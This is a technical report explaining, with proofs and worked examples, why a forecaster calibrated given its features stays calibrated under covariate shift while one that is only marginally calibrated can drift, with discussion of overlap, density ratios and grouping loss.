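# Why conditional calibration survives covariate shift and marginal calibration does not

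## What do calibration, covariate shift and unresolvable questions mean?

A forecaster, whether a person, a crowd or a computer program, is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. To check this, someone records the forecasts, waits for the outcomes and counts how often the events at each probability happened.

Measuring calibration requires known answers, but some of the questions for which people most want a probability will never have one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how much each of 13 US government policies would change the number of deaths from COVID-19. A country either adopts a mask mandate or does not, so nobody can observe how many people would have died under the other choice. Because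 the estimates could not be scored against the truth, the forecasters were also asked to predict one another's estimates. The evidence of their skill came from other questions, which did resolve. The same problem arises for AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want an AI system, the Scientist AI, to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, including hypotheses whose truth no one has observed.

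### Questions and populations

The features X of a question are whatever someone has recorded about it before knowing the answer, including its topic, time horizon, wording and the evidence on file. The outcome Y is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A forecaster is a function f that turns features into a probability. For example, the question might be "Will the fisheries bill pass by June?", with last week's head count of votes on file. If x is the features of this question and the forecaster replies 30%, then f(x) = 0.3.

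The resolvable population, P, consists of the questions whose answers become known, and these are the only ones on which anybody can score the forecaster. The target population, Q, consists of the questions on which somebody wants to trust it, in this case unresolvable ones. The same letters also stand for shares, so P(Y=1) is the share of questions in P whose answer is yes. (All this takes for granted that an unresolvable question has a true answer which nobody can get at. For a question about what a dead minister knew, that seems safe. For "Would the bill have passed if the session had run another week?" it is more debatable.)

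A small invented example illustrates most of the definitions. Suppose X records only a question's topic, and there are two topics. Bill questions are about whether a backbencher's bill has the votes to pass. Knowledge questions are about whether a minister had read some report before a vote. P contains 1,000 questions, of which 800 are bill questions and 200 are knowledge questions that a leak or a public inquiry happened to settle. Q contains 20% bill questions, about votes that never took place, and 80% knowledge questions, because ministers do not usually disclose what they had read.

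The true conditional probability η(x) is the share of questions with features x whose answer is yes, written P(Y=1 | X=x), where the bar reads "given". If the answer is yes for 80 of the 800 bill questions and 120 of the 200 questions about ministers' knowledge, η is 0.1 for the bill questions and 0.6 for the knowledge questions. These values depend on which features X contains. If X also included the head count of votes, the bill questions would split into a large group of bills almost certain to fail and a small group likely to pass, each with its own η.

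The density ratio w(x) = Q(X=x) / P(X=x) measures how much more common the features x are in the target population than in the resolvable one. It is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for bill questions and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for knowledge questions. For continuous features, w is a ratio of densities instead of shares, which is how *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction under covariate shift, defines it. The paper also describes a common way to estimate w, which is to mix questions from both populations and train a classifier to predict from the features which population each came from. If the mix has equal numbers from each population, a knowledge question comes from Q with probability 0.8, and the odds of 4 to 1 equal w. Because this method uses no answers, we can measure w even where nobody will ever learn Y, but we cannot measure η on Q there.

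### Marginal and conditional calibration

Take all the questions in one population that receive the same forecast v. They form the level set of v. The forecaster is marginally calibrated on that population if a share v of them come true, for every v it uses:

E[Y | f(X)=v] = v,

where E stands for the average. This is the property that a track record can show directly. Conditional calibration is more demanding. It requires the forecast to equal the true conditional probability at every value of the features, f(x) = η(x).

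A forecaster can be marginally calibrated while knowing nothing about any individual question. In the example, P has 80 + 120 = 200 yes answers among 1,000 questions. If a forecaster gives 20% every time, the level set of 0.2 is the whole population, and exactly 20% of those questions resolve yes. The forecaster is therefore perfectly marginally calibrated, though it needs only the overall base rate. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, call calibration "a relatively weak property" because the constant predictor has it. A conditionally calibrated forecaster would have to give 10% on bills and 60% on ministers.

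A forecaster doesn't have to be constant to be marginally calibrated without being conditionally calibrated. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, gives an example with three types, A, B and C, whose true average outcomes are 2, 6 and 10. Gatti's application is insurance, so outcomes need not be 0 or 1. Half the population is of type A and a quarter each of types B and C. Predicting 5 for everyone is marginally calibrated. Predicting 2 for A and 8 for both B and C is also marginally calibrated, because the prediction is 2 too high for B and 2 too low for C. Only the predictions 2, 6 and 10 are conditionally calibrated.

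Gatti also explains the difference by the sets over which a forecaster must be right on average. A conditionally calibrated forecaster must be right on average over every set defined by the features, such as the Bs alone, or the As and Cs together. Marginal calibration requires this only for sets defined by the forecaster's own forecasts, and the constant forecaster has only one such nonempty set, which is everybody.

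Conditional calibration implies marginal calibration. Among questions with features x, a share η(x) have the answer yes, so the share of yes answers in a level set of f is the average of η over that set. If f = η, then η equals v everywhere on the level set where f = v, so its average there is also v. In symbols, E[Y | f(X)] = E[η(X) | f(X)] = f(X). The converse is false, and the base-rate forecaster is a counterexample.

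Calibration is also different from skill. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two forecasts of the next day's variance in the returns on a heavily traded US stock-index future from 2008 to 2022. The forecast that used trading data from within the day had a clearly better average score, but it failed a standard test of marginal calibration (p = 0.001) that the other forecast passed (p = 0.991).

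The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, captures some of what calibration misses. Lower is better, and on P in the invented example, the constant forecaster gets 0.16 and the conditionally calibrated one gets 0.12. But a score alone does not show how much a forecaster could improve. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a Brier score of 0.15 can belong to a forecaster with the best possible probabilities or to one with poor ones, depending on how much of the outcome is chance. In what follows, a "good record" means marginal calibration on P.

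### Other names for the same properties

The terminology in the calibration literature is confusing. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) complain of "a perplexing variety" of terms for calibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that plain-English definitions sometimes wrongly describe calibrated forecasts as the true probabilities given the features.

"Conditional calibration" is probably the most confusing of these terms. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use it for forecasts that are right conditional on the forecast itself, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), which is marginal calibration as defined above. They leave out the features deliberately, following the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that one should judge a forecaster only on its forecasts and the outcomes. Dimitriadis and Puke define conditional calibration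 relative to a chosen body of information, which may be the forecast or something richer. That is perhaps the best usage, because it requires saying what the calibration is conditional on. In this report, it is always conditional on the features.

Resin and colleagues use "marginal calibration" in a second sense, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency. A forecaster that gave 25% on every bill question and 0% on every knowledge question would meet this requirement on P, because its forecasts would average 20%, the same as the overall frequency, even though only 10% of the events it gave 25% came true.

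| Condition | Name here | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right at every value of the features | Conditional calibration | Gatti: strong calibration |
| The forecast is right on average within each level set | Marginal calibration | Gatti and Resin and colleagues: auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin: conditional calibration |
| The average forecast equals the overall share of yes answers | (none) | Resin and colleagues: marginal calibration. Gatti: global unbiasedness |

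### Changes in the mix and changes in the link

The joint distribution of features and outcomes factors into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) is the mix of questions, and P(Y | X) is the link between features and answers. For yes/no questions, the link is η. Q factors the same way, so it can differ from P in its mix, its link or both.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of features, P(X) ≠ Q(X), while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature.) *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses this definition in studying calibration, and one of its examples is medical diagnosis across different patient populations. In the invented example, the mix of questions changes from 80/20 to 20/80, while bill questions still come true 10% of the time and knowledge questions 60% of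 the time.

The mix will almost certainly change, if only because people choose which questions go into P. For example, a screening prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) favours questions on which two good forecasters could reasonably differ by 20 percentage points or more. Nobody applies that filter to the unresolvable questions that come up in a policy debate.

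Concept shift is a change in the link. Perhaps ministers had read the report in 60% of the cases that leaked, but in only 30% of the cases that stayed secret. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the term for a change in the link while the mix holds still. They list the case where both change separately, and remark that they consider it impossible to solve. Here concept shift covers any change in the link, whatever the mix does. (The same survey turned up published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one on which the link does change.)

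Comparing the link at x in two populations makes sense only if x occurs in both. Overlap is the condition that every kind of question in Q also occurs in P. If no leak or inquiry had ever settled a knowledge question, P would contain none, so the share of them with the answer yes would be zero divided by zero, and w would be infinite. Chen and Xia (2026) prove the general result in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, showing that the source's conditional probability can take any value on features that never occur in the source population. The usual measure of concept shift, which averages the difference between the two links, therefore has no definite value and cannot be estimated from any amount of data. Without overlap, the assumption that the link stays the same has no content for the questions that P lacks.

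Overlap also depends on how much information X includes. It is easy to get if X includes only the topic, but harder if X includes the full wording of each question, because nearly every question is then unique. If X includes a note that the question cannot be resolved, overlap fails because no question in P has that note.

### From a good record to trust

A question counts as unresolvable only if waiting will never resolve it. On *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, questions from prediction markets have no recorded answer until the market resolves, and until then the organisers score forecasts by their distance from the crowd's. These questions move into P once they resolve, but the policy counterfactuals of Karger and colleagues never will, and Q consists of questions like those counterfactuals.

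The inference at issue runs from a premise about P to a conclusion about Q:

- Premise: E_P[Y | f(X)=v] = v for every forecast v.
- Conclusion: E_Q[Y | f(X)=v] = v for every forecast v.

The subscripts show which population the average is taken over. In words, the inference is that because 70% of the resolved questions the forecaster rated at 70% turned out to be yes, the answer is also yes for 70% of the questions it rates at 70% that nobody can check. People rely on some version of this inference whenever they ask a superforecaster about a counterfactual or accept a well-tested model's probability for a hidden fact. We can establish the premise by counting outcomes, up to sampling error, but we can't count outcomes for questions nobody can check, so any support for the conclusion has to come from an argument about how Q differs from P.

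## Why does calibration given the features survive a change in the mix of questions?

If only the mix of questions changes between P and Q (covariate shift), a conditionally calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on Q, whatever the new mix is.

### The proof

Assume conditional calibration on P, an unchanged link and overlap. For any x that occurs in Q:

1. E_Q[Y | X=x] = E_P[Y | X=x], because the link is the same.
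2. E_P[Y | X=x] = f(x), because the forecaster is conditionally calibrated on P.

So E_Q[Y | X] = f(X), which is conditional calibration on Q. Now take the level set of any forecast v:

3. E_Q[Y | f(X)=v] = E_Q[ f(X) | f(X)=v ] = v, because conditional calibration implies marginal calibration in any population, Q included.

P(X) drops out at line 1. Both sides of that line hold x fixed, so it makes no difference how common x is in either population. The new mix Q(X) comes back in at line 3 as a set of weights, but all the numbers being weighted are v. With finitely many feature values, the share of yes answers in the level set is

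Σ Q(x) η(x) / Σ Q(x) = v Σ Q(x) / Σ Q(x) = v,

where the sums run over the x with f(x) = v. Any other weights would give the same answer.

If the forecaster is only marginally calibrated, we can't use line 2. We know only that Σ P(x) η(x) / Σ P(x) = v. This fixes the average of η under P's weights, but the average under other weights may differ from v.

Statisticians have long known a version of this. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) credits a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira with showing that, under covariate shift, a model flexible enough to contain the true relation needs no adjustment for the new population, given enough training data, while an over-constrained model may need one. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) similarly notes that the best possible model stays the same when only the distribution of features changes.

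### Two forecasters with equally good calibration

Take two types of question. Type A questions come true 90% of the time and type B questions 50% of the time. They are equally common in P, but Q is 20% A and 80% B. With 1,000 questions in each population, the counts are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 questions, 450 yes | 200 questions, 180 yes |
| Type B | 500 questions, 250 yes | 800 questions, 400 yes |
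| Both types | 70% yes | 58% yes |

One forecaster separates the types, giving 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B, while another gives 0.7 to every question. Both are perfectly marginally calibrated on P. On Q, the first forecaster is still exactly right, because 180 of the 200 A questions is 90% and 400 of the 800 B questions is 50%. The second still gives 0.7, but the true share is now 0.58.

Calibration survives the change, but the score can still get worse. The separating forecaster's Brier score goes from 0.17 on P to 0.218 on Q because more of Q's questions are coin flips. That is worse than the 0.21 the constant forecaster gets on P. So a worse score on new questions doesn't by itself show that a forecaster has lost calibration.

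We could also correct the constant forecaster if we knew the density ratio w, which is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. Weighting each yes in P by w gives a yes share of (0.4 × 450 + 1.6 × 250) / 1,000 = 0.58, without a single answer from Q. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove the general result that, given overlap and an unchanged link, the average of any loss over the target equals its w-weighted average over the source. But a forecaster that gives 0.58 to everything is still wrong about both A and B, and it will need another correction for the next target. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes the same limitation for prediction sets, which are ranges built to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Reweighting restores their guarantee on average, but it doesn't ensure that the guarantee roughly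 holds at each feature value.

A forecaster can be calibrated on average and still do much worse than this on some questions. Liu, Cai and Li (2023) give an example in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, where the forecaster must name a number that exceeds the outcome 90% of the time. The feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and x. The policy that meets the requirement with the smallest numbers on average is to name x when x is at most 0.9, which is always high enough, and 0 when x is larger, which is never high enough. The forecaster is then right exactly 90% of the time overall, but it would be right 0% of the time on a target made up only of questions with x above 0.9.

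(Some marginally calibrated forecasters are safe, though. If a forecaster gives a different probability to every feature value, each level set contains one kind of question, and marginal calibration is the same thing as conditional calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) simulates a forecaster of this kind that is badly overconfident. It gives 99% where the true conditional probability is 73%, and changing the mix of features leaves that gap as it was. The trouble comes from pooling different kinds of question under one number.)

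### What each condition rules out

Keeping the mix of questions the same doesn't preserve calibration if the link between forecasts and outcomes changes, as a counterexample from Afrin and Shihab shows. A forecaster gives 1/4 to half the questions and 3/4 to the other half, and these forecasts match how often the events happen in the source population. In the target population, the forecasts occur in the same proportions, but the events given 1/4 happen three quarters of the time and those given 3/4 happen one quarter of the time. The mix is unchanged and half of all answers are still yes, but every forecast is off by 0.5.

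Whether the link has changed depends on which features X contains. If X contains no features, the constant forecaster above is conditionally calibrated, but the link is then just the base rate, which fell from 0.7 to 0.58. If X includes the question type, the link stays the same and only the mix of types changes. Adding the type won't fix every kind of shift. Wu and colleagues point out that the true conditional probability stays calibrated under any reweighting by features, but that reweighting by outcomes can break its calibration. For example, if yes answers are easier to discover than no answers, they will be overrepresented among the resolved questions of a given type.

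**Overlap.** Suppose there is also a type C that never resolves, so P has no C questions, and that Q is one third each of A, B and C. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B is conditionally calibrated on P whatever it gives to C. If it gives C 0.9 and the true share is 0.3, then only 60% of the questions in Q that receive 0.9 come true, even though 0.9 is still right for A.

More data from P can't fix this, and an argument adapted from Afrin and Shihab shows how large the error can be. If the true share for C might be either 1/4 or 3/4, any single forecast is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. We could instead assume that the forecaster is right about C. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) does something similar by calling a model "correctly specified" only if it matches the true function on both the source and the target. With that assumption, the proof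 works, but the track record doesn't support the part of the assumption that concerns C.

Overlap is a weak demand in that the exact theorem allows a type that is one in a million in P to make up half of Q, as long as the forecaster is exactly right about it. Learning from data is harder when w is extreme. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls calibration under covariate shift "hopeless" if w is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved, but that claim is about getting a calibrated forecaster in the first place.

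**The forecast must depend only on the listed features.** Suppose X records only the type, but the forecaster also hears rumours. In P, half the B questions come with a hopeful rumour, and 90% of these come true. The other half come with a gloomy rumour, and 10% of these come true. The forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.1 and is perfectly calibrated in P. In Q, half the B questions come true whichever rumour they come with. Half come true in P as well, so the outcome rate given X has not changed. But only half of the B questions given 0.9 come true in Q. The proof fails at line 2, which treats the forecast as a function of x, because two questions with the same x can now receive different forecasts.

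The remedy is to put the rumour into X, which exposes the example as a changed link. Afrin and Shihab accordingly require the forecast to be a fixed function of the complete input, including the random seed if the forecaster uses one. For a language model that reads the whole text of a question, this means that X must include the whole text, and then overlap is hard to get. They had language models judge whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarization, and trained a classifier on the wording of the questions to tell one task from another. In the typical pair of tasks it separated the two perfectly. Reweighting the source questions then achieved nothing: the average Brier score on the target was 0.362 with the weights and 0.362 without. (They trained each classifier on only about 40 texts, so some of that perfect separation may be overfitting. Still,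 it would be surprising if mathematics problems and summaries overlapped much in their wording.)

### Forecasters that are nearly right

No real forecaster equals η exactly, so the theorem is only useful if small errors on P stay reasonably small on Q. Define the expected calibration error on Q as the average gap between a forecast and the share of its level set that comes true:

ECE_Q = E_Q | E_Q[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

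Within a level set, this gap is the average of η − f. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, and weighting by w turns an average over P into an average over Q. Therefore

ECE_Q ≤ E_Q |η − f| = E_P[ w |η − f| ].

There are two convenient ways to bound the right-hand side. Replacing w by its largest value gives

E_P[ w |η − f| ] ≤ w_max × E_P |η − f|,

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

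E_P[ w |η − f| ] ≤ √E_P[w²] × √E_P[(η − f)²],

which is the root mean square of w times the root mean square error.

The constant forecaster in the 50/50 example is off by 0.2 on every question. Its calibration error on Q is 0.12, E_P[w|η − f|] is 0.20, and the bounds are 0.23 with the root mean squares and 0.32 with w_max. The bounds are loose here because the forecast is too low for A and too high for B, so the two errors partly cancel in the calibration error.

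They can also be tight, and this is the case to worry about. Keep Q at 20% A and 80% B, but let P be 98% A and 2% B, and consider a forecaster that gives 0.9 to everything. It is exactly right on A and off by 0.4 on B, so its average error on P is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. Out of 1,000 resolved questions we would expect 892 to come true instead of 900. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 9, so the record would look excellent. On Q, 58% come true and the forecaster is off by 0.32. The density ratio for B is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, and 40 × 0.008 = 0.32, exactly the bound. (The root-mean-square bound is 5.66 × 0.0566, which is also 0.32.)

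Another forecaster, off by 0.008 on both A and B, has the same average error on P. Its error on Q is at most 0.008, because neither group has a larger error that the new mix could weight more heavily. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule. If the error is averaged as a p-th power, the shift can multiply it by at most w_max^(1/p), which is w_max for the average error (p = 1) and √w_max for the root mean square error (p = 2). For the largest error at any feature value, the factor is 1.

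Ordinary training can pick a forecaster whose errors are concentrated where Q puts more weight. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) construct an example with two candidates. The first is off by at most ε everywhere, and the second is perfect on most of P but badly wrong in the small region that Q favours. The second has a slightly lower mean squared error on P, so least squares selects it even with unlimited data. Its mean squared error on Q is just under w_max × ε², while the first candidate's is at most ε². If ε is 0.1 and w_max is 25, the root mean square error on Q is almost 0.5 instead of at most 0.1. The paper also gives a training method that avoids this problem without any knowledge of Q. It compares two candidates only on the questions where their predictions differ by more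 than a set threshold, so tiny gains elsewhere can't offset large errors in one region.

Which bound is better depends on the shift. Suppose w is 40 for only one question in a thousand in P and close to 1 for the rest. If the average error is 0.01 and the root mean square error is 0.02, the bound using w_max is 0.4, which is nearly useless, while the bound using root mean squares is about 0.03. Isaev and colleagues show that E_P[w²] is never larger than w_max. In a problem they construct, m resolved questions give an effective sample size of only about m / E_P[w²] for the target. By that rule of thumb, the 1,000 questions in the 98/2 example have an effective sample size of about 31, not far above the 20 type B questions they contain.

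All of these bounds need some measure of |η − f| on P, which a calibration record doesn't provide. The constant forecaster in the 50/50 example has zero calibration error on P, but its average |η − f| is 0.2. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) instead bounds the squared calibration error on the target using quantities that can be estimated, mainly the Brier score on P weighted by w. But a Brier score includes the randomness of the outcomes, so the weighted score is still 0.218 for the separating forecaster, whose calibration error on Q is zero. The bound also includes a term for error in estimating w, which multiplies the excess error of the classifier used for the estimate by (1 + w_max)⁴, or about 2.8 million when w_max is 40.

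## How far can average calibration drift when the mix changes?

If a forecaster is only marginally calibrated on P, we can write down exactly how miscalibrated it will be on Q. As before, we assume overlap and an unchanged link, and we look at the set of inputs that receive a forecast v.

1. E_P[η | f=v] = v, because the forecaster is marginally calibrated on P.
2. E_Q[Y | f=v] = E_P[wη | f=v] / E_P[w | f=v], because moving from P to Q multiplies the weight of each kind of question by w.

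Now subtract v from line 2, writing v as E_P[η | f=v]. Over a common denominator, the numerator is the average of wη minus the average of w times the average of η, which is the covariance of w and η. So

E_Q[Y | f=v] − v = Cov_P(w, η | f=v) / E_P[w | f=v].

If Q favours the questions that are more likely to come true among those with the same forecast, the covariance is positive and the forecast is too low on Q. If Q favours the less likely ones, the forecast is too high. The denominator measures how common the level set is in Q compared with P, so dividing by it leaves only the change of mix inside the level set.

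In the two-type example, the constant forecaster has one level set. Half of it has η = 0.9 and w = 0.4, and the other half has η = 0.5 and w = 1.6. The average of w is 1, the average of η is 0.7, and the average of wη is (0.36 + 0.80)/2 = 0.58, so the covariance of w and η is 0.58 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.12. This is the drop from 0.7 to 0.58 that we counted earlier.

Survey statisticians use a similar formula. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) cites a 1988 result by Bethlehem that the bias from people who don't reply depends on the covariance between people's answers and their probability of replying. A survey with a 30% response rate can therefore be accurate if the people who reply are typical, and even a 90% response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

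We don't need to know η to use the formula. Because w depends only on a question's features, Cov_P(w, Y | f=v) equals Cov_P(w, η | f=v). Yes/no answers from P are therefore enough, as they were for reweighting. It's harder to say anything when the target distribution is unknown or when w is too extreme to estimate.

### A bound on the drift

A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Writing sd for a standard deviation taken over P,

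|E_Q[Y | f=v] − v| ≤ sd(η | f=v) × sd(w | f=v) / E_P[w | f=v].

The drift is therefore at most the spread of the true conditional probabilities inside the level set multiplied by the relative spread of the density ratio there, so it is zero if either spread is zero.

In the two-type example, η always differs from its average by 0.2 and w by 0.6, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is exactly the drift. The bound equals the drift whenever w is a straight-line function of η inside the level set, which is always true with only two types.

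This bound applies a known result, the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality, inside a level set. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) states the inequality's general form in terms of the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) expresses the chi-square divergence as the largest value, over all functions of the features, of the squared difference in means divided by the variance. So we can't improve on the bound if we know only the spreads of η and w.

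We can also bound the calibration error of the whole forecaster. The share of Q in a level set is its share of P times E_P[w | f=v], which cancels the denominator in the formula, so

ECE_Q = E_P |Cov_P(w, η | f)| ≤ √E_P[Var(w | f)] × √E_P[Var(η | f)].

For the constant forecaster, this bound is 0.12, compared with the earlier 0.23 from root mean squares. It is tighter because it includes only the variation of w inside level sets, but it applies only to forecasters that are marginally calibrated on P.

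Average calibration can drift far even when η has a small spread, if w is extreme. In the earlier case, P is 98% type A and 2% type B, while Q is 20% type A and 80% type B. A forecaster that gives 0.892 to everything is perfectly calibrated on P. The standard deviation of η is only 0.056, but the standard deviation of w is 5.57. Their product is 0.312, which is exactly the gap between the forecast of 0.892 and the average η of 0.58 on Q.

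### Shifts that do no harm

Marginal calibration survives if w depends only on the forecast. Suppose Q contains three times as many questions forecast at 90% as P does and fewer of the others, but within each level set its questions are drawn at random from the same level set in P. Then w is constant within each level set and the covariance is zero. The forecaster will be right as often as before at each probability, although how often it uses each probability will change.

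Calibration also survives if w varies within the level set but is uncorrelated with η. For example, a level set at 0.5 might contain three equally common types of question, with η of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If Q doubles the share of the middle type and halves the other two, half of the questions still resolve yes. This is luck, though. A different target could just as well double the share of the type at 0.2, and then fewer than half would resolve yes.

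Dong and colleagues prove a general result of the same kind. Under covariate shift, the share of yes answers at a given forecast is the same in both populations if and only if the average of η over that forecast's level set is the same in both. The proof is short because the share of yes answers in a level set equals the average of η there. The condition is equivalent to zero covariance, and it is much weaker than requiring the two populations to have the same mix of features. It also doesn't require the forecaster to be calibrated on P. If the forecaster is miscalibrated there, the covariance formula still gives the change in the share of yes answers from P to Q, and zero covariance means the forecaster's error is the same on Q as on P.

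The example has a single feature x, which follows a bell curve centred at −0.5 in the source and at +0.5 in the target. The forecast is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Both formulas give valid probabilities only for x between −2 and 2. At x = −1 and x = 1, the forecast is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. The shift moves weight from −1 to 1, but both points have the same forecast and the same true probability, so the forecast there is 0.25 too high before and after the shift.

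The symmetry of η matters here. If η were instead 0.3 at −1 and 0.7 at 1, with the same forecast, 41% of the questions in this level set would come true in the source, where −1 is e (about 2.7) times as common as 1. In the target the proportions are reversed, so 59% would come true.

### The converse

These harmless shifts are special cases. A forecaster stays marginally calibrated under *every* covariate shift that respects overlap only if f = η almost everywhere, meaning except perhaps on kinds of question that together make up a zero share of P.

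To prove it, take a forecaster with f ≠ η on some positive share of P. If it isn't marginally calibrated on P, it fails already, since Q = P is one of the allowed targets. If it is, then η must vary inside some of its level sets. Now let Q select questions in proportion to their chance of a yes, so that w(x) = η(x) / E_P[η]. Putting this w into the covariance formula gives

E_Q[Y | f=v] − v = Var_P(η | f=v) / v.

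The right-hand side is positive in every level set where η varies. (At v = 0, η averages zero over the level set, so it is zero throughout and does not vary.) So this one shift breaks calibration in every mixed level set.

A mild shift can be enough to disturb average calibration. For the constant forecaster in the 50/50 example, the largest w is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the share of yes answers rises by 0.04/0.7, from 70% to about 75.7%. Such a shift is also plausible, since people may well prefer to ask about things that look likely. It is still covariate shift because the selection depends only on the features, not on the answer.

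Someone with one target in mind needs the covariance to vanish only for that target's w, not for every w, and a crude forecaster might manage that. But the unresolvable questions that people will want to ask aren't fixed in advance, so protection against more than one shift would be useful. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), which a later section discusses, takes a middle course between one shift and every shift. It proves that calibration carries over when the density ratio belongs to a class of functions chosen beforehand.

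### Grouping loss

The variance of η inside level sets is called the grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Meelis Kull and Peter Flach with identifying it, and connects the case where it is zero to the statistical idea of sufficiency. A forecast is sufficient in this sense if, once we know it, the features give no more information about the outcome.

Grouping loss is one of three parts of a forecaster's expected score. Write c(v) for the share of questions forecast at v that come true. For the Brier score,

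E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − η)²] + E[(η − Y)²].

The first term is the calibration loss, which a track record shows. The second is the grouping loss, the error from giving one number to questions with different true probabilities. The last is the irreducible loss, which even the forecaster f = η would incur, because outcomes are partly random. A similar decomposition holds for every strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true probabilities.

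On P, the constant forecaster's Brier score of 0.21 splits into 0 + 0.04 + 0.17. On Q, its score of 0.258 splits into 0.0144 + 0.0256 + 0.218. The first two terms, calibration loss and grouping loss, add up to 0.04 in both cases because the forecaster is off by 0.2 on every question. These errors cancel out on average on P, which is why its calibration loss there is zero. The shift to Q leaves them only partly cancelled and so turns some of the grouping loss into calibration loss.

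Accuracy can't be used to detect grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct classifiers that are perfectly calibrated and always choose the more likely answer, but whose probabilities differ from η almost everywhere. The construction only requires each forecast to be on the same side of 50% as its η.

### Measuring grouping loss

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration loss because it depends on η, and each question usually gets only one outcome. In the same 2022 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues introduced an estimator that gives a lower bound on grouping loss. It splits each level set into regions of similar questions and compares the share of yes answers in each. If the questions forecast at 70% split into two equal halves that come true 60% and 80% of the time, the variance of η in that level set is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Any variation within the halves would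 add to this variance.

Two corrections are necessary. Regions differ somewhat by chance even when η is constant, so the raw figure is too high. For n questions in a level set, with n_j of them in region j and a share μ_j of those coming true, the estimate is

Σ (n_j/n)(μ_j − c)² − [ Σ (n_j/n) μ_j(1 − μ_j)/(n_j − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1) ].

With 100 questions in the example above, 50 in each half, the correction reduces 0.010 to about 0.008. The other correction is for binning. Real forecasts take many values, so the method groups nearby ones, and a bin that mixes forecasts of 0.68 and 0.72 will contain some variation in η that the forecaster did distinguish. The method estimates this variation and subtracts it.

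The choice of regions matters most. Perez-Lebel and colleagues chose them with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the questions on whichever feature best separates yes from no. They used the network's internal representation of each input as the features. They grew the tree on half the data and measured the shares on the other half, so that noise fitted by the tree wouldn't count as a real difference between regions.

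They applied this to image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the outcome is whether the classifier's top guess is right. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also tested BART, a language model trained to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, on five topics it had seen in training and five it had not. The table gives the losses before and after recalibration by isotonic regression, which maps each forecast to a new one using a fitted curve that never decreases.

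| Model and test data | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| BART, seen topics | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, unseen topics | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny would pass any ordinary calibration test on ImageNet-R, but its grouping loss is about the same as the constant forecaster's in the two-type example. A loss of 0.039 means a typical spread in η of about 20 percentage points, or 14 if the score adds the errors on both outcomes, as the paper's general definition does. The networks did worse than average on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos, and better on sketches and art, so the recalibrated network could well be miscalibrated on a target made up mostly of tattoos.

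On familiar data the estimates of grouping loss are close to zero, and none of the networks exceeded 0.003 on ordinary ImageNet. A loss that small doesn't guarantee good calibration under every shift. The forecaster that gave 0.892 to everything in the 98/2 example also has a grouping loss of 0.003, and its forecasts were off by 0.31 on Q.

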